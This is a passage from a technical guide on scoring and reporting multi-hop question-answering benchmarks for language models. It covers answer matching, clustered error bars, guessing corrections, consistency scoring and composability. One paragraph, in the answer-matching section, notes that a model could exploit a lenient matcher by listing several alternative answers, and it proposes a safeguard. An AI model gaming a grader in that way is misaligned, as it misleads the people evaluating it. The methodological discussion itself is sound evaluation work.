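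For numerical answers, the program should read the value and its unit and allow a suitable margin. *EffGen* accepts a difference of less than 0.01, which is sensible for a sum of money but far too strict for a rounded population figure. Chandak and colleagues tell their marking model to accept a relative error of less than 1%, measured against the average of the two numbers. This suits populations but not years, since 1984 and 1990 differ by only about 0.3%. Years should match exactly unless the question asks for an approximate date.

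### Questions with several answers

If a question asks for any one of several answers, the program only has to check whether the reply is in the set. If it asks for all of them, the score should reflect both wrong additions and omissions. For a set of answers S from the model and a reference set A,

precision = |S ∩ A| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ A| / |A|.

Suppose a question asks for every city where the director of The Salt Road has lived, and the reference set is Brenna, Lorvik, Olmen and Tesk. A model that answers "Brenna, Lorvik, Port Amsel" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.57. The formula is the same as for token F1, but it counts whole answers instead of words, so a partly correct name gets no credit.

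Kim and colleagues use only precision for BioHopR, whose questions each have many correct answers. They convert the reply and each reference to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and accept the reply if its cosine similarity to any reference is above 0.9. When they asked for one answer, GPT-4o's precision was 32.88% on one-hop questions and 14.57% on two-hop ones. When they asked for all the answers, precision fell to 8.09% and 3.46%. Using precision alone favors a model that gives one safe answer, and without recall, readers can't tell whether the longer lists found more of the correct answers.

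Some of the BioHopR scores also seem to reflect marking problems. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, scored 0.16% and 0.00%. In the published example, the program marked the model's opening words, "Alright, let's think about this", as its answer. Three OpenAI models have the same two-hop score, 14.57%, and two of them have identical scores in all 12 relation types. An error in processing the results seems a more likely explanation than a shared ability, which Kim and colleagues suggest as a possibility.

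Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, have a more complete method for lists of 3 to 10 answers:

1. Split the reply and the reference into separate items.
2. Measure the word overlap between every item in one list and every item in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap.
4. Ask a language model whether each pair means the same thing.
5. Count unpaired items in the reply as wrong, then calculate precision and recall.

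The one-to-one pairing stops a model from earning credit twice by repeating an item. It also reduces the judgements needed for two lists of ten from a hundred to ten. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that when a model judged the whole list at once, its marks agreed poorly with human marks, because the judging model tended to accept a list when most of the items looked plausible.

Step 3 is the weak point because it can mark a correct answer wrong. "NYC" shares no words with "New York City", so the program may pair it with something else. For a templated benchmark, the program can reduce this problem by comparing aliases from the graph before it measures word overlap.

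### Answer matching

Exact match can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently from the reference, and F1 can give a high score to a wrong answer that shares most of the reference's words. Answer matching instead has a second language model read the question, the reference and the reply, and decide whether the reply means the same as the reference. This is easier than judging the reply without a reference, because the matcher doesn't need to know who John Cecil's grandfather was, only that "the 5th Earl" and "the 6th Earl" are different people.

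Chandak and colleagues compared several scoring methods against whether a model answered correctly without seeing any options, which they treated as the true result. They first tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, because a rule-based program can check those answers reliably.

They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

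Pₒ is the share of answers on which the two markers agree. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if both accepted answers at their average rate. The correction matters because a marker that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 70% of the time if 70% of the answers are right. In that case Pₑ is 0.745 and π is about −0.18, which is worse than chance.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
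| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Asking whether each option is true, one at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option with the most probable text | 0.07 |

A very small model that matched responses against the reference answer did much better than a very large model that judged them without it. Judging options one at a time gave almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% compared with 52%, but the two methods often disagreed about which answers were correct. An average score can look right because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

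The 0.26 for multiple choice measures how well success with options predicts success without them, not how accurately programs mark letters. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the question right only when it had options. Some of those answers were guesses, and in other cases the model may have recognised an answer that it couldn't produce. Multiple choice directly measures whether a model can recognise Lorvik as the right city, but answer matching is the better test of whether it can work out the answer for itself.

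No program can supply the correct grades for answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded four models' replies to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They graded about 800 replies for each set, then kept the 493 and 126 questions, respectively, that both considered specific enough to answer without options and to have only one correct answer. The larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and over 80% of the errors by the strongest of them came from accepting wrong answers.

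Changing the scoring method also changed the order of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues ranked. When the models had to answer without options, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, and WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout fell in the GPQA-Diamond ranking. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise, perhaps because their developers had trained them mainly for conversation. Using a different matcher did not significantly change the rankings. These models are now old, so their individual positions matter less than the change in order.

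Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter replies when they weren't given options. With options, they often solved the problem, found that their result wasn't listed and tried again.

Most existing multiple-choice benchmarks would lose many questions if converted to open-ended form, since a question like "Which of these is correct?" makes no sense without its options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions. Templated multi-hop questions convert easily because a question like "In which city was the director of The Salt Road born?" already specifies that the answer is a city, and the builder should have checked that only one answer is correct.

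Chandak and colleagues instruct the matcher to accept a reply that covers everything in the reference, even if it also gives other possible answers. Read literally, that instruction would allow "Lorvik, Brenna or Tesk". They did not test whether a model could exploit this. The simplest protection is to ask the model for one final answer in a marked place, send only that answer to the matcher, and tell the matcher to reject lists of alternatives.

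### When the reference itself is incomplete

A matcher compares a reply with the reference, so it can match accurately and still mark a true answer wrong. The key to the Shah Shuja question leaves out his siblings, so even a perfect matcher would reject Aurangzeb, as would a person who had only the reference. Chandak and colleagues' human markers also compared replies with the reference, on questions chosen for having one answer. Their near-perfect agreement therefore shows that models can match answers, but not that the references are complete.

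Feng and colleagues checked reference-based grading against the facts. They took 998 answers that five systems had given to questions from two older datasets, and two people fact-checked 400 of them without seeing the reference. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers originally marked wrong against the reference were correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

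The table shows how automatic methods did on the 384 answers that the people could classify. Each method gives a score from 0 to 1, and a perfect method would have zeros in both columns. The language-model methods all used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Method | Average score given to wrong answers | Average score lost on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
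| Reference appears in the answer | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| Model with references, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Model with references, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Exact match rejected about 82% of the correct answers here, compared with 42% in the same team's earlier test. Because its error rate varies this much, testers can't apply a fixed correction afterwards. The matchers did far better, but still withheld a sixth to a fifth of the credit that correct answers should have received. In an earlier set of 624 answers, a yes-or-no matcher wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference answers were incomplete.

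FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own system, accepts a reply that matches the reference. Otherwise, it checks the reply against notes from Wikipedia, which it gathers from the question alone so that the reply can't influence the search. Compared with the yes-or-no matcher, FactForm more than halved the credit lost on correct answers, but it also gave wrong answers more credit. Looking up facts could reveal a second director whom the database had left out, but it wouldn't help with an invented film.

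If a matcher can return "cannot judge", a person should mark the answers that receive this verdict. In Feng and colleagues' development tests, 79% to 89% of these answers were correct, so leaving them out would remove mostly good answers.

### Checking the matcher

Few researchers check automatic marking against human judgement. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automatic marking, only 14 (23%) had done so. In their own tests on factual questions, exact match was among the worst marking methods and language models were among the best. Token F1 with a pass mark of 0.2 ranked in the middle on one dataset. Word-overlap results depended heavily on the pass mark, and the ranking of methods varied with the dataset and the model being marked. Benchmark builders therefore can't assume that a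 marking method that worked on one benchmark will work on another.

With templates, the program can generate much of the test for the matcher. For each of a few hundred questions, it can produce correct replies from the key's aliases and from sentences that contain the key. It can produce wrong replies from the bridge entity, the head entity, the distractors, and lists that include the key among other names. A matcher that accepts the 6th Earl should fail this test.

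The program can only test mistakes that the builder thought of, so people should also mark a sample of real replies, both accepted and rejected. They should record whether each reply matches the reference and, separately, whether it is true. The matcher or its prompt needs work if it misjudges whether replies match, and the answer key needs work if following it means accepting a false reply or rejecting a true one.

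Using several matchers can also expose doubtful cases. Lelièvre and colleagues removed any reasoning from each reply, then took the majority verdict of three models from different companies. All three agreed on 92.1% of the short answers in English and 97.0% in Kiswahili, and the team found no meaningful tendency for a model to favour replies from its own company's models. But three matchers with the same incomplete reference will often make the same mistake, so the facts still need checking even when the matchers agree.

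### Which score to use

| What the model has to give | Suitable score | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| An option letter | Accuracy | Stray letters, unreadable replies, and scripts that delete "A" |
| The text of an option | Accuracy, after identifying the option chosen | Options that differ by one character or word |
| One name | Exact match with aliases, then answer matching for the rest | Missing aliases, and short names that fit several entities |
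| A date | Comparison of day, month and year, as far as the question asks | Different formats, and numerical margins applied to years |
| A number | Comparison of values with a margin set for that relation | Units, minus signs and decimal points |
| Any one of several answers | Whether the answer is in the full set | Correct answers missing from the source |
| A complete list | Precision and recall over whole items, paired one to one | Repeated items, and precision reported without recall |
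| A phrase copied from a passage | Exact match and token F1 together | Wrong phrases that share most of their words with the right one |
| An explanation or other free sentence | Answer matching, checked against people | Hedged replies and incomplete references |

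## Reporting a score and comparing models

Suppose a builder writes ten wordings for each of 100 chains, making 1,000 questions. A model that doesn't know where Petrell was born will probably get all ten versions of the Salt Road question wrong, and one that does know will probably get most of them right. Ten answers from one question family therefore provide much less information than ten answers about unrelated films. This affects how the builder should divide the data and how precise the final score is.

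Separate families can be related too. The questions about The Salt Road and The Glass Year come from different chains but share a template, so a model that misreads the template may get both wrong.

### Splitting the data

If a benchmark has a training set, all versions of a question should go in the same split, so that a model can't reuse an answer from training. PathQuestion has 7,105 questions in 2,923 families, and Hernandez and colleagues assigned each whole family to the training, development or test set.

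Whether to also keep whole templates apart between training and test sets depends on what the score is meant to show. Researchers who train systems to turn questions into database queries have faced the same choice. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the usual splits put the same query in both sets, with only the names and wording changed. One of their datasets has 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries. They built a simple system that picks a query pattern from the training set and fills in the names. It can never produce a new pattern, yet it was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. When they kept each query on one side of the split, this system could no longer work, and leading systems struggled too.

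*EHRSQL* (2023), a set of questions about health records, puts every template in every split and divides only the paraphrases between splits, so it tests whether a system can handle new wording. *TrustSQL* (2024) includes both familiar and unfamiliar query structures in its test set, which makes it the better example for a multi-hop benchmark with a training set. The builder can keep some templates, such as "director, then place of birth", out of the training set and report scores on familiar and new templates separately.

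### Averages and error bars

When families differ in size, the largest ones can dominate the score. The family average gives each family equal weight. If F is the set of families and sᵢ is the score on question i, it is

(1/|F|) Σ_f (1/|f|) Σᵢ sᵢ,

where the inner sum covers the |f| questions in family f. Suppose a small test has ten wordings of the Salt Road question and one wording each of two others. A model that gets only the Salt Road questions right scores 83% if every question counts equally, but 33% if every family does.

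If all families are the same size, the two averages are identical, but the standard error still needs correcting. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on unlimited similar questions. For n independent questions and accuracy p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 questions and 70% accuracy, it is about 1.4 percentage points.

For families of m questions, the correction is called the *design effect*:

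D = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where r is the correlation between scores on two questions from the same family. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets both right or both wrong. Dividing the number of questions by D gives the effective sample size. With ten questions per family and r = 0.6, D is 6.4, so the 1,000 questions are worth only about 156 independent ones, and the standard error is 3.7 points.

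| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 67.2–72.8 |
| 0.2 | 357 | 2.4 | 65.2–74.8 |
| 0.4 | 217 | 3.1 | 63.9–76.1 |
| 0.6 | 156 | 3.7 | 62.8–77.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 61.0–79.0 |

Adding more wordings of each question barely increases the effective sample size. With r = 0.6, writing 100 wordings instead of ten would raise it only from 156 to 166. Keeping the total at 1,000 questions but using 200 chains with five wordings each would raise it to 294.

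The main paper on this problem in model evaluation is by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It gives a more general formula that doesn't require equal families or a separate estimate of r:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same family. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the error grows. Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, which has many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in several languages, and 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H.

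With ten languages per problem, the MGSM figure implies a correlation of about 0.28. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) filled 100 maths templates 20 times each with different names and numbers. They found that 93% of the sampling variance came from differences between templates, which implies a correlation of about 0.4. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore on the high side, although different wordings of one multi-hop question may be more strongly correlated because they depend on the same facts. A builder should calculate the error from the benchmark's own results.

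Enevoldsen and colleagues' test had a standard error of 2.29 points even with 2,000 questions, made from 100 templates with 20 fillings each. Doubling the fillings from 10 to 20 had reduced the error by only 3%, and halving it would take about 400 templates. Ten templates were enough to rank the models in nearly the same order as all 100 did (a rank correlation of 0.96), but those models varied widely in ability, so ten may not be enough to separate two similar ones.

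Another way to get the error bar is to draw whole families at random with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) did this by drawing whole templates from a set of 100, each filled in ten ways to give 1,000 questions. Someone building a multi-hop benchmark should also draw whole templates if the result is meant to apply to new combinations of relations, though the error estimate is unreliable with only a handful of templates. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles such clustered data.

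### How far scores move between fillings

The best-known measurements of how scores vary between versions of a templated test come from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 school maths problems into templates and filled each one 50 times, making 50 versions of a 100-question test. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores across the versions differed by over 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. The team took this variation as a sign that the models' reasoning was fragile.

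Much of the variation in scores between versions of the test could be sampling noise. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* compared the range of each model's scores with the uncertainty in a 100-question score. Llama3-8B scored between about 69% and 81%, which was within the expected interval. If the questions were independent, a model with 75% accuracy would typically have a gap of about 19 points between its best and worst scores on 50 such tests. The real gaps were smaller, probably because every version used the same 100 templates.

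Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that models did worse on the new versions than on the original problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, estimated the uncertainty by resampling templates, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in about half of those eight models.

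A non-significant result doesn't show that a model's score was unaffected, since 100 original problems give only a rough baseline. Enevoldsen and colleagues combined results from many models and languages and found a clear average drop. They estimate that a model that gets a question right 70% of the time in its original form would get the altered version right about 63% of the time. But the problem with the larger numbers can also arise in multi-hop benchmarks. If a program replaces famous films with obscure ones, a lower score may only mean that the model knows less about obscure films.

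### Comparing two models

Two models that answer the same questions should be compared question by question, because they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. With families of equal size, the builder can apply this to the family scores.

Suppose Model A scores 70% and Model B scores 66% on the 1,000 questions above, with r = 0.6 for both. If their scores are unrelated, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 5.3 points. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.7 points, but the 95% interval still runs from about −3 to +11 points, so the result doesn't show that A is better. The real gap would have to be about 10 points for this test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Under fairly simple assumptions, Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point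 gap takes about 1,000 independent questions.

Asking each question several times reduces the noise from a model that varies its answers. The tester should average the scores for each question before calculating the error, because five attempts at the Salt Road question still count as only one question in the sample.

### Correcting for guessing

A four-option score includes lucky guesses. The standard correction is the adjustment used earlier for choices-only scores, (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m), where m is the number of options. It turns 70% on four options into 60%.

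The correction assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or is equally likely to choose any of the four options. This assumption fails when a model can rule out some of the options. The model in the earlier example could identify the correct answer to 40% of the questions and rule out two options on the rest, and its raw score was also 70%. The correction gives 60%, which is 20 points above the true 40%.

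Tempting distractors cause the opposite error, making the correction underestimate what a model knows. A model that knows 60% of the answers and chooses a distractor on the rest scores 60%, which the correction lowers to 47%. Scores below chance become negative.

If every question has four options, the correction doesn't change the order of the models. It also doesn't make the score more precise, because it scales the standard error along with the score, from 3.7 points to 4.9 in the example. The raw score should therefore remain the main result, with the corrected score beside it as a rough estimate.

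### Requiring every version to be right

An average can hide the fact that a model answers the Salt Road question correctly in eight wordings and fails in two. Consistency scoring extends the strict rule for option orders to every version of a question, so a model that fails any version gets no credit for that question. *VAR-MATH* (2025) does this with up to five versions of each maths problem.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied a stricter rule to 136 families of four questions. The questions are meant to be easy for people, and more than half involve images. They are not multi-hop questions, and the variants can have different answers. The team ran each question six times on 18 models. A family's score is the probability that four runs drawn from the six are all correct for every question, which requires 16 correct answers. For a question with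 c correct runs, that probability is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The program multiplies the results for the four questions. One failure in six runs of one question therefore cuts the family's score from 1 to 5/15, or a third.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when scored for consistency. Differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the consistency score.

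Some of this fall is expected, because a model must get all 16 answers right to pass a family. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If all 16 answers were independent, it would pass 70% of families. If repeated runs always agreed but the four questions were independent, it would pass 91.5%. It actually passed 92.4%, so most of its failures seem to have come from particular questions that it kept getting wrong. Among the top 12 models, the correlation within families was only 0.09 to 0.20, which means that failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others.

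Consistency scores depend on the number of versions and runs, so testers should compare them only when both numbers are the same. One badly worded version can also make a model fail a whole family. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although it had passed a manual check. When most models fail the same version in a templated benchmark, testers should reread the paraphrase before attributing the failures to the models.

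### When model results decide which questions stay

Removing the questions that every model missed raises every score. Suppose two models get 600 and 450 of 1,000 questions right, and all the tested models miss the same 100. Removing those 100 raises the scores from 60% and 45% to 66.7% and 50%, and widens the gap from 15 points to 16.7. For their chemistry benchmark, Khodadad and colleagues removed the questions that every tested model missed and reported those models' scores on the remaining 971. If some of the removed questions were valid, those scores overestimate how well the models would do on everything the pipeline produces.

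Keeping only the questions that one model missed can change the ranking. Suppose Models X and Y each get 80% of 1,000 questions right, and their errors are unrelated. If the builder keeps only the 200 that X missed, X scores 0% and Y scores about 80%, even though they did equally well on the original questions. Running X again would raise its score if its errors were random slips, but not if it lacked the facts. The test set of 2WikiMultiHopQA consists of questions that a single-hop model failed, so it has the same bias against models of that kind.

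Kelly and colleagues used a milder version of this rule. A question qualified only if at least one model on a panel of five, later seven, failed it at least once in four runs. When they had a spare variant with no fault, they also dropped the easiest one. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target them directly. Newer models may still share weaknesses with older ones. The 86% figure therefore describes questions chosen because models had trouble with them, and would probably be higher for easy questions in general.

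Two of the maths teams took the safer course of using model failures only to choose what a person should check. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Enevoldsen and colleagues reviewed the templates that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong and left that model out of their comparison. A reviewer should also check some questions that models got right, because a faulty answer key can give credit for a wrong answer, and checking only failures misses those errors.

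### What to disclose

Small details of the test can matter more than the difference between two models. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that changing the answer format moved accuracy by 64 points. Using the wrong chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply) lowered scores on two-hop questions by 8 to 10 points. A benchmark report should therefore include:

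- the date of the source data, the rules for drawing chains and distractors, and the number of errors found in the final audit, with its sample size
- the number of questions, families and templates, and which of these the builder kept apart when splitting the data
- each model's family average, with its clustered standard error, the chance score and the results for each template
- paired differences between models, with intervals, for every comparison the team made
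- the choices-only scores and the results of the tests that remove a hop
- the number of versions and runs behind any consistency score, and the raw score beside any score corrected for guessing
- every rule that used model results to remove or keep questions, the models involved, the number of questions affected, and the scores before and after
- the exact model versions, prompts, chat templates and sampling settings, the marking code, and the number of unreadable replies
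- each model's answer to every question, labelled by family and template, so that others can recalculate the scores and error bars.

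## What a correct answer shows about the model's reasoning

An error bar shows how much a score might change with a different sample of questions, but not how the model found its answers. Even on an item that has passed every earlier check, a model might pick Lorvik for any of four reasons.

| Explanation | On the Salt Road question | How a tester can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the whole fact | The model has read that the film's director comes from Lorvik | Use invented facts |
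| Combination | It knows that Petrell directed the film and that she was born in Lorvik, and connects the two | Ask about each fact separately and compare |
| Elimination | It knows that the other three cities are wrong | Ask without options |
| Luck | It guesses | Ask again with the options in other orders |

The explanations can overlap, for example when a model rules out Tesk and then guesses among the rest.

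Tao and colleagues measured how much answer options help models. They wrote 216 questions about long documents, using invented entities, and asked 16 models each question with and without four options. The wrong options were the ends of false chains in the documents. The models averaged 41% without options and 58% with them. Random guessing on the questions they missed without options would have raised the average to 55%, so luck could account for most of the gain.

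The gains differed widely between models, though. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 52.6% to 79.6%. Guessing would have raised it only to about 64%, so the model probably eliminated some options or recognised answers it had failed to produce. Qwen 3.7 Max's score rose from 26.4% to 35.2%, less than it would have risen by guessing, presumably because the false chains led the model to choose wrong options.

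### Not knowing a fact and not combining two

Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model may have lacked a fact or failed to connect two facts that it knew.

If the model in the earlier example, which gets each fact right 90% of the time, always combines the facts it knows, it answers 81% of two-hop questions and 66% of four-hop questions correctly without answer options. If it guesses among four options whenever a fact is missing, it scores 86% and 74%. The score falls by 12 points even though the model never fails to combine facts. A decline with the number of hops is therefore not evidence that longer chains are harder to reason about.

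Two models with different weaknesses can also get the same score. For example, both might answer 567 of 1,000 two-hop questions correctly when given no answer options. One might know both facts for 810 questions and combine them correctly 70% of the time, while the other knows both facts for only 567 questions but always combines them correctly. Learning more facts would help the second model, but it wouldn't fix the first model's failures to combine facts it already knows.

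*Composability* distinguishes these cases. The tester asks the model about each fact separately, keeps the multi-hop questions for which the model got every fact right, and calculates the share of these questions the model answered correctly. The two models here have composabilities of 70% and 100%.

A model that can't combine facts at all would still have a composability of 25% if it guessed among four options. Lucky guesses on the single-fact questions lower composability, because they add questions whose facts the model doesn't know. It is therefore best to ask both kinds of question without options. The tester should also report how many questions went into the figure, since a model that knows few facts may know only the famous ones, where shortcuts are more likely.

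The questions left out of the calculation are also useful. If a model often gets the Salt Road question right but can't say who directed the film, it is probably using a shortcut.

In a system that searches for documents, the model may never have received the fact it needed. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) examined 6,401 hops from MuSiQue questions. In 30.7% of them, the search missed the right passage. In another 27.3%, it found the passage, but a language model judged that the retrieved text did not contain the fact. A tester who checked only whether the search found the right passage could wrongly blame those failures on the model's reasoning. The true share may be a little lower than 27.3%, because the judge was stricter than human markers.

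### How well models combine facts they know

Yang and colleagues measured composability on SOCRATES, their dataset filtered to remove shortcuts. When models had to answer immediately, the best one reached about 80% composability if the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year. For example, a model that could give someone's birth year and the winner of a Nobel prize that year could almost never combine the two facts. Models combined facts far more often when they could write out their steps, so missing knowledge was not the main obstacle.

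These results also show why a single composability figure can mislead. Nearly all the SOCRATES questions have a year as the bridge. If a model knew the facts equally often in both groups, rates of 5% for years and 80% for countries would average about 7%, which is close to the rate for years and hides the much higher rate for countries. Testers should report composability separately for each type of bridge entity.

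The strongest models have improved greatly since then. In many of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, from January 2026, the answer to the first hop is a number. For example, one question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The questions have no answer options, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%, well above guessing, but the questions differ too much from those in SOCRATES for a direct comparison.

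Greenblatt also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the single-fact questions, and it answered 99.7% correctly. It answered 96.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse than the older Claude Opus 4, which answered 31% of the two-hop questions and 7% of the three-hop questions correctly. Nearly all of Opus 4.5's failures without written reasoning must therefore have come from combining the facts.

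In a related experiment, Greenblatt asked models to add two numerical facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right without written steps, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum of two facts, the scores dropped to 7.3% and 36.0%. The models could recall two facts and add them, but had much more trouble using the result to look up another fact.

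Two benchmarks with the same number of hops can also give quite different results depending on which facts they use. On a set of two-hop questions chosen to use better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Subramani later estimated that GPT-6 Astra can handle four to five hops. That estimate is rough, but it suggests that findings about what models can't do without writing out their reasoning go out of date quickly.

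Much smaller models still struggle, even when the prompt supplies every fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens of text. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Only the largest models of the standard transformer design reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. By contrast, Opus 4.5 could follow two or three hops perfectly through tables in its prompt if Greenblatt repeated the problem and the tables.

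### How models learn to combine facts without writing

A model trained on single facts may not learn to combine them. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on an invented world of 500 people connected by 20 relations. The training text contained all the single facts and some of the multi-hop questions, and the test used the remaining questions.

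Models trained on about 20,000 two-hop questions answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly. They needed ten times as many training questions to pass 80% accuracy on three hops, and 100 times as many, or about two million, for four hops. In a world with half as many people and relations, the increases were fivefold and twentyfold. Teaching the models shorter chains first reduced the data they needed, but the amount still grew with every hop.

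The cause was mainly the number of possible relation patterns. With 20 relations, there are 400 two-hop patterns and 160,000 four-hop ones. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the models learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. A model may learn the patterns it sees without learning to follow chains in general, which is another reason to keep some patterns out of a benchmark's training set.

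The models also needed more layers for longer chains, because they found one bridge entity after another as information passed through the network.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that a model can know two facts but be unable to combine them because of how it learned them. They trained an eight-layer model on a set of single facts, but used only some of those facts in its two-hop training questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the fact needed for the second hop had appeared in a two-hop training question. If the model had seen that fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued. It didn't matter much whether the fact needed for the first hop had appeared in a two-hop training question.

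In the Salt Road example, such a model might identify Petrell correctly in its lower layers. But if it had learned her birthplace only from direct questions about her, its upper layers would not have been trained to look it up from a bridge entity. The researchers tested this explanation by training the upper layers to do such lookups, still using single facts, and performance improved substantially. Running the signal through the same layers twice also worked, because the layers that had learned to look up single facts could then handle the second hop.

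These were small models trained on symbols, so large commercial models may behave differently. However, the result fits with *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, which trained existing models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one, possibly because real facts appear in many contexts in their original training data, including as part of longer chains.

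A correct answer to a multi-hop question about invented facts is therefore strong evidence that the model combined the facts it was trained on. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a short period of training may have left the model able to recite the new facts but not use them.

### Replacing what the model already knows

Putting invented facts in documents avoids that problem, but a model that then does badly may be poor at reasoning, or it may lack the background knowledge that normally helps it. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two versions of the same world, built from Wikidata. One uses real names and the other uses invented ones. Apart from the names, the facts, documents and 1,200 multi-hop questions are the same. For example, a question about the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born becomes one about the city where Derek Veylan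 was born. Related names stay related, so Vancouver and George Vancouver become Metronis and Altheon Metronis.

The difference between a model's scores in the two worlds shows how much it gains from what it already knows. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in four conditions:

| What the model could use | Difference between the real and invented worlds |
|---|---|
| Memory alone | About 20 points of token F1 (about 20 against almost 0) |
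| One search for documents | Wider, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini |
| Alternating searches and written reasoning | Narrower than with memory alone, by 5.2 and 10.3 points |
| The right documents, plus unrelated ones | None, or in favour of the invented world |

The last row suggests that the invented questions were no harder to reason about. The models had more trouble finding the right documents in the invented world, and searching again after each reasoning step partly made up for this. A tester who saw only the single-search result might have concluded that the models were bad at reasoning about unfamiliar people.

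Another approach is to use real facts that are too recent for the model to have learned. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the age of the facts matters. On a set of film questions from March 2024, Qwen2-72B, whose training data ended in June 2023, scored 24.4%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with training data up to mid-2024, scored 43.9%. On questions about facts that change quickly, the scores were 5.4% and 22.3%. Better reasoning may explain part of the improvement, but much of it probably came from newer training data.

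HybridRAG-Bench takes its questions from recent research papers in three fields. Four models scored between about 23% and 44% even when answering from memory alone, and letting them search the papers usually added 7 to 29 points.

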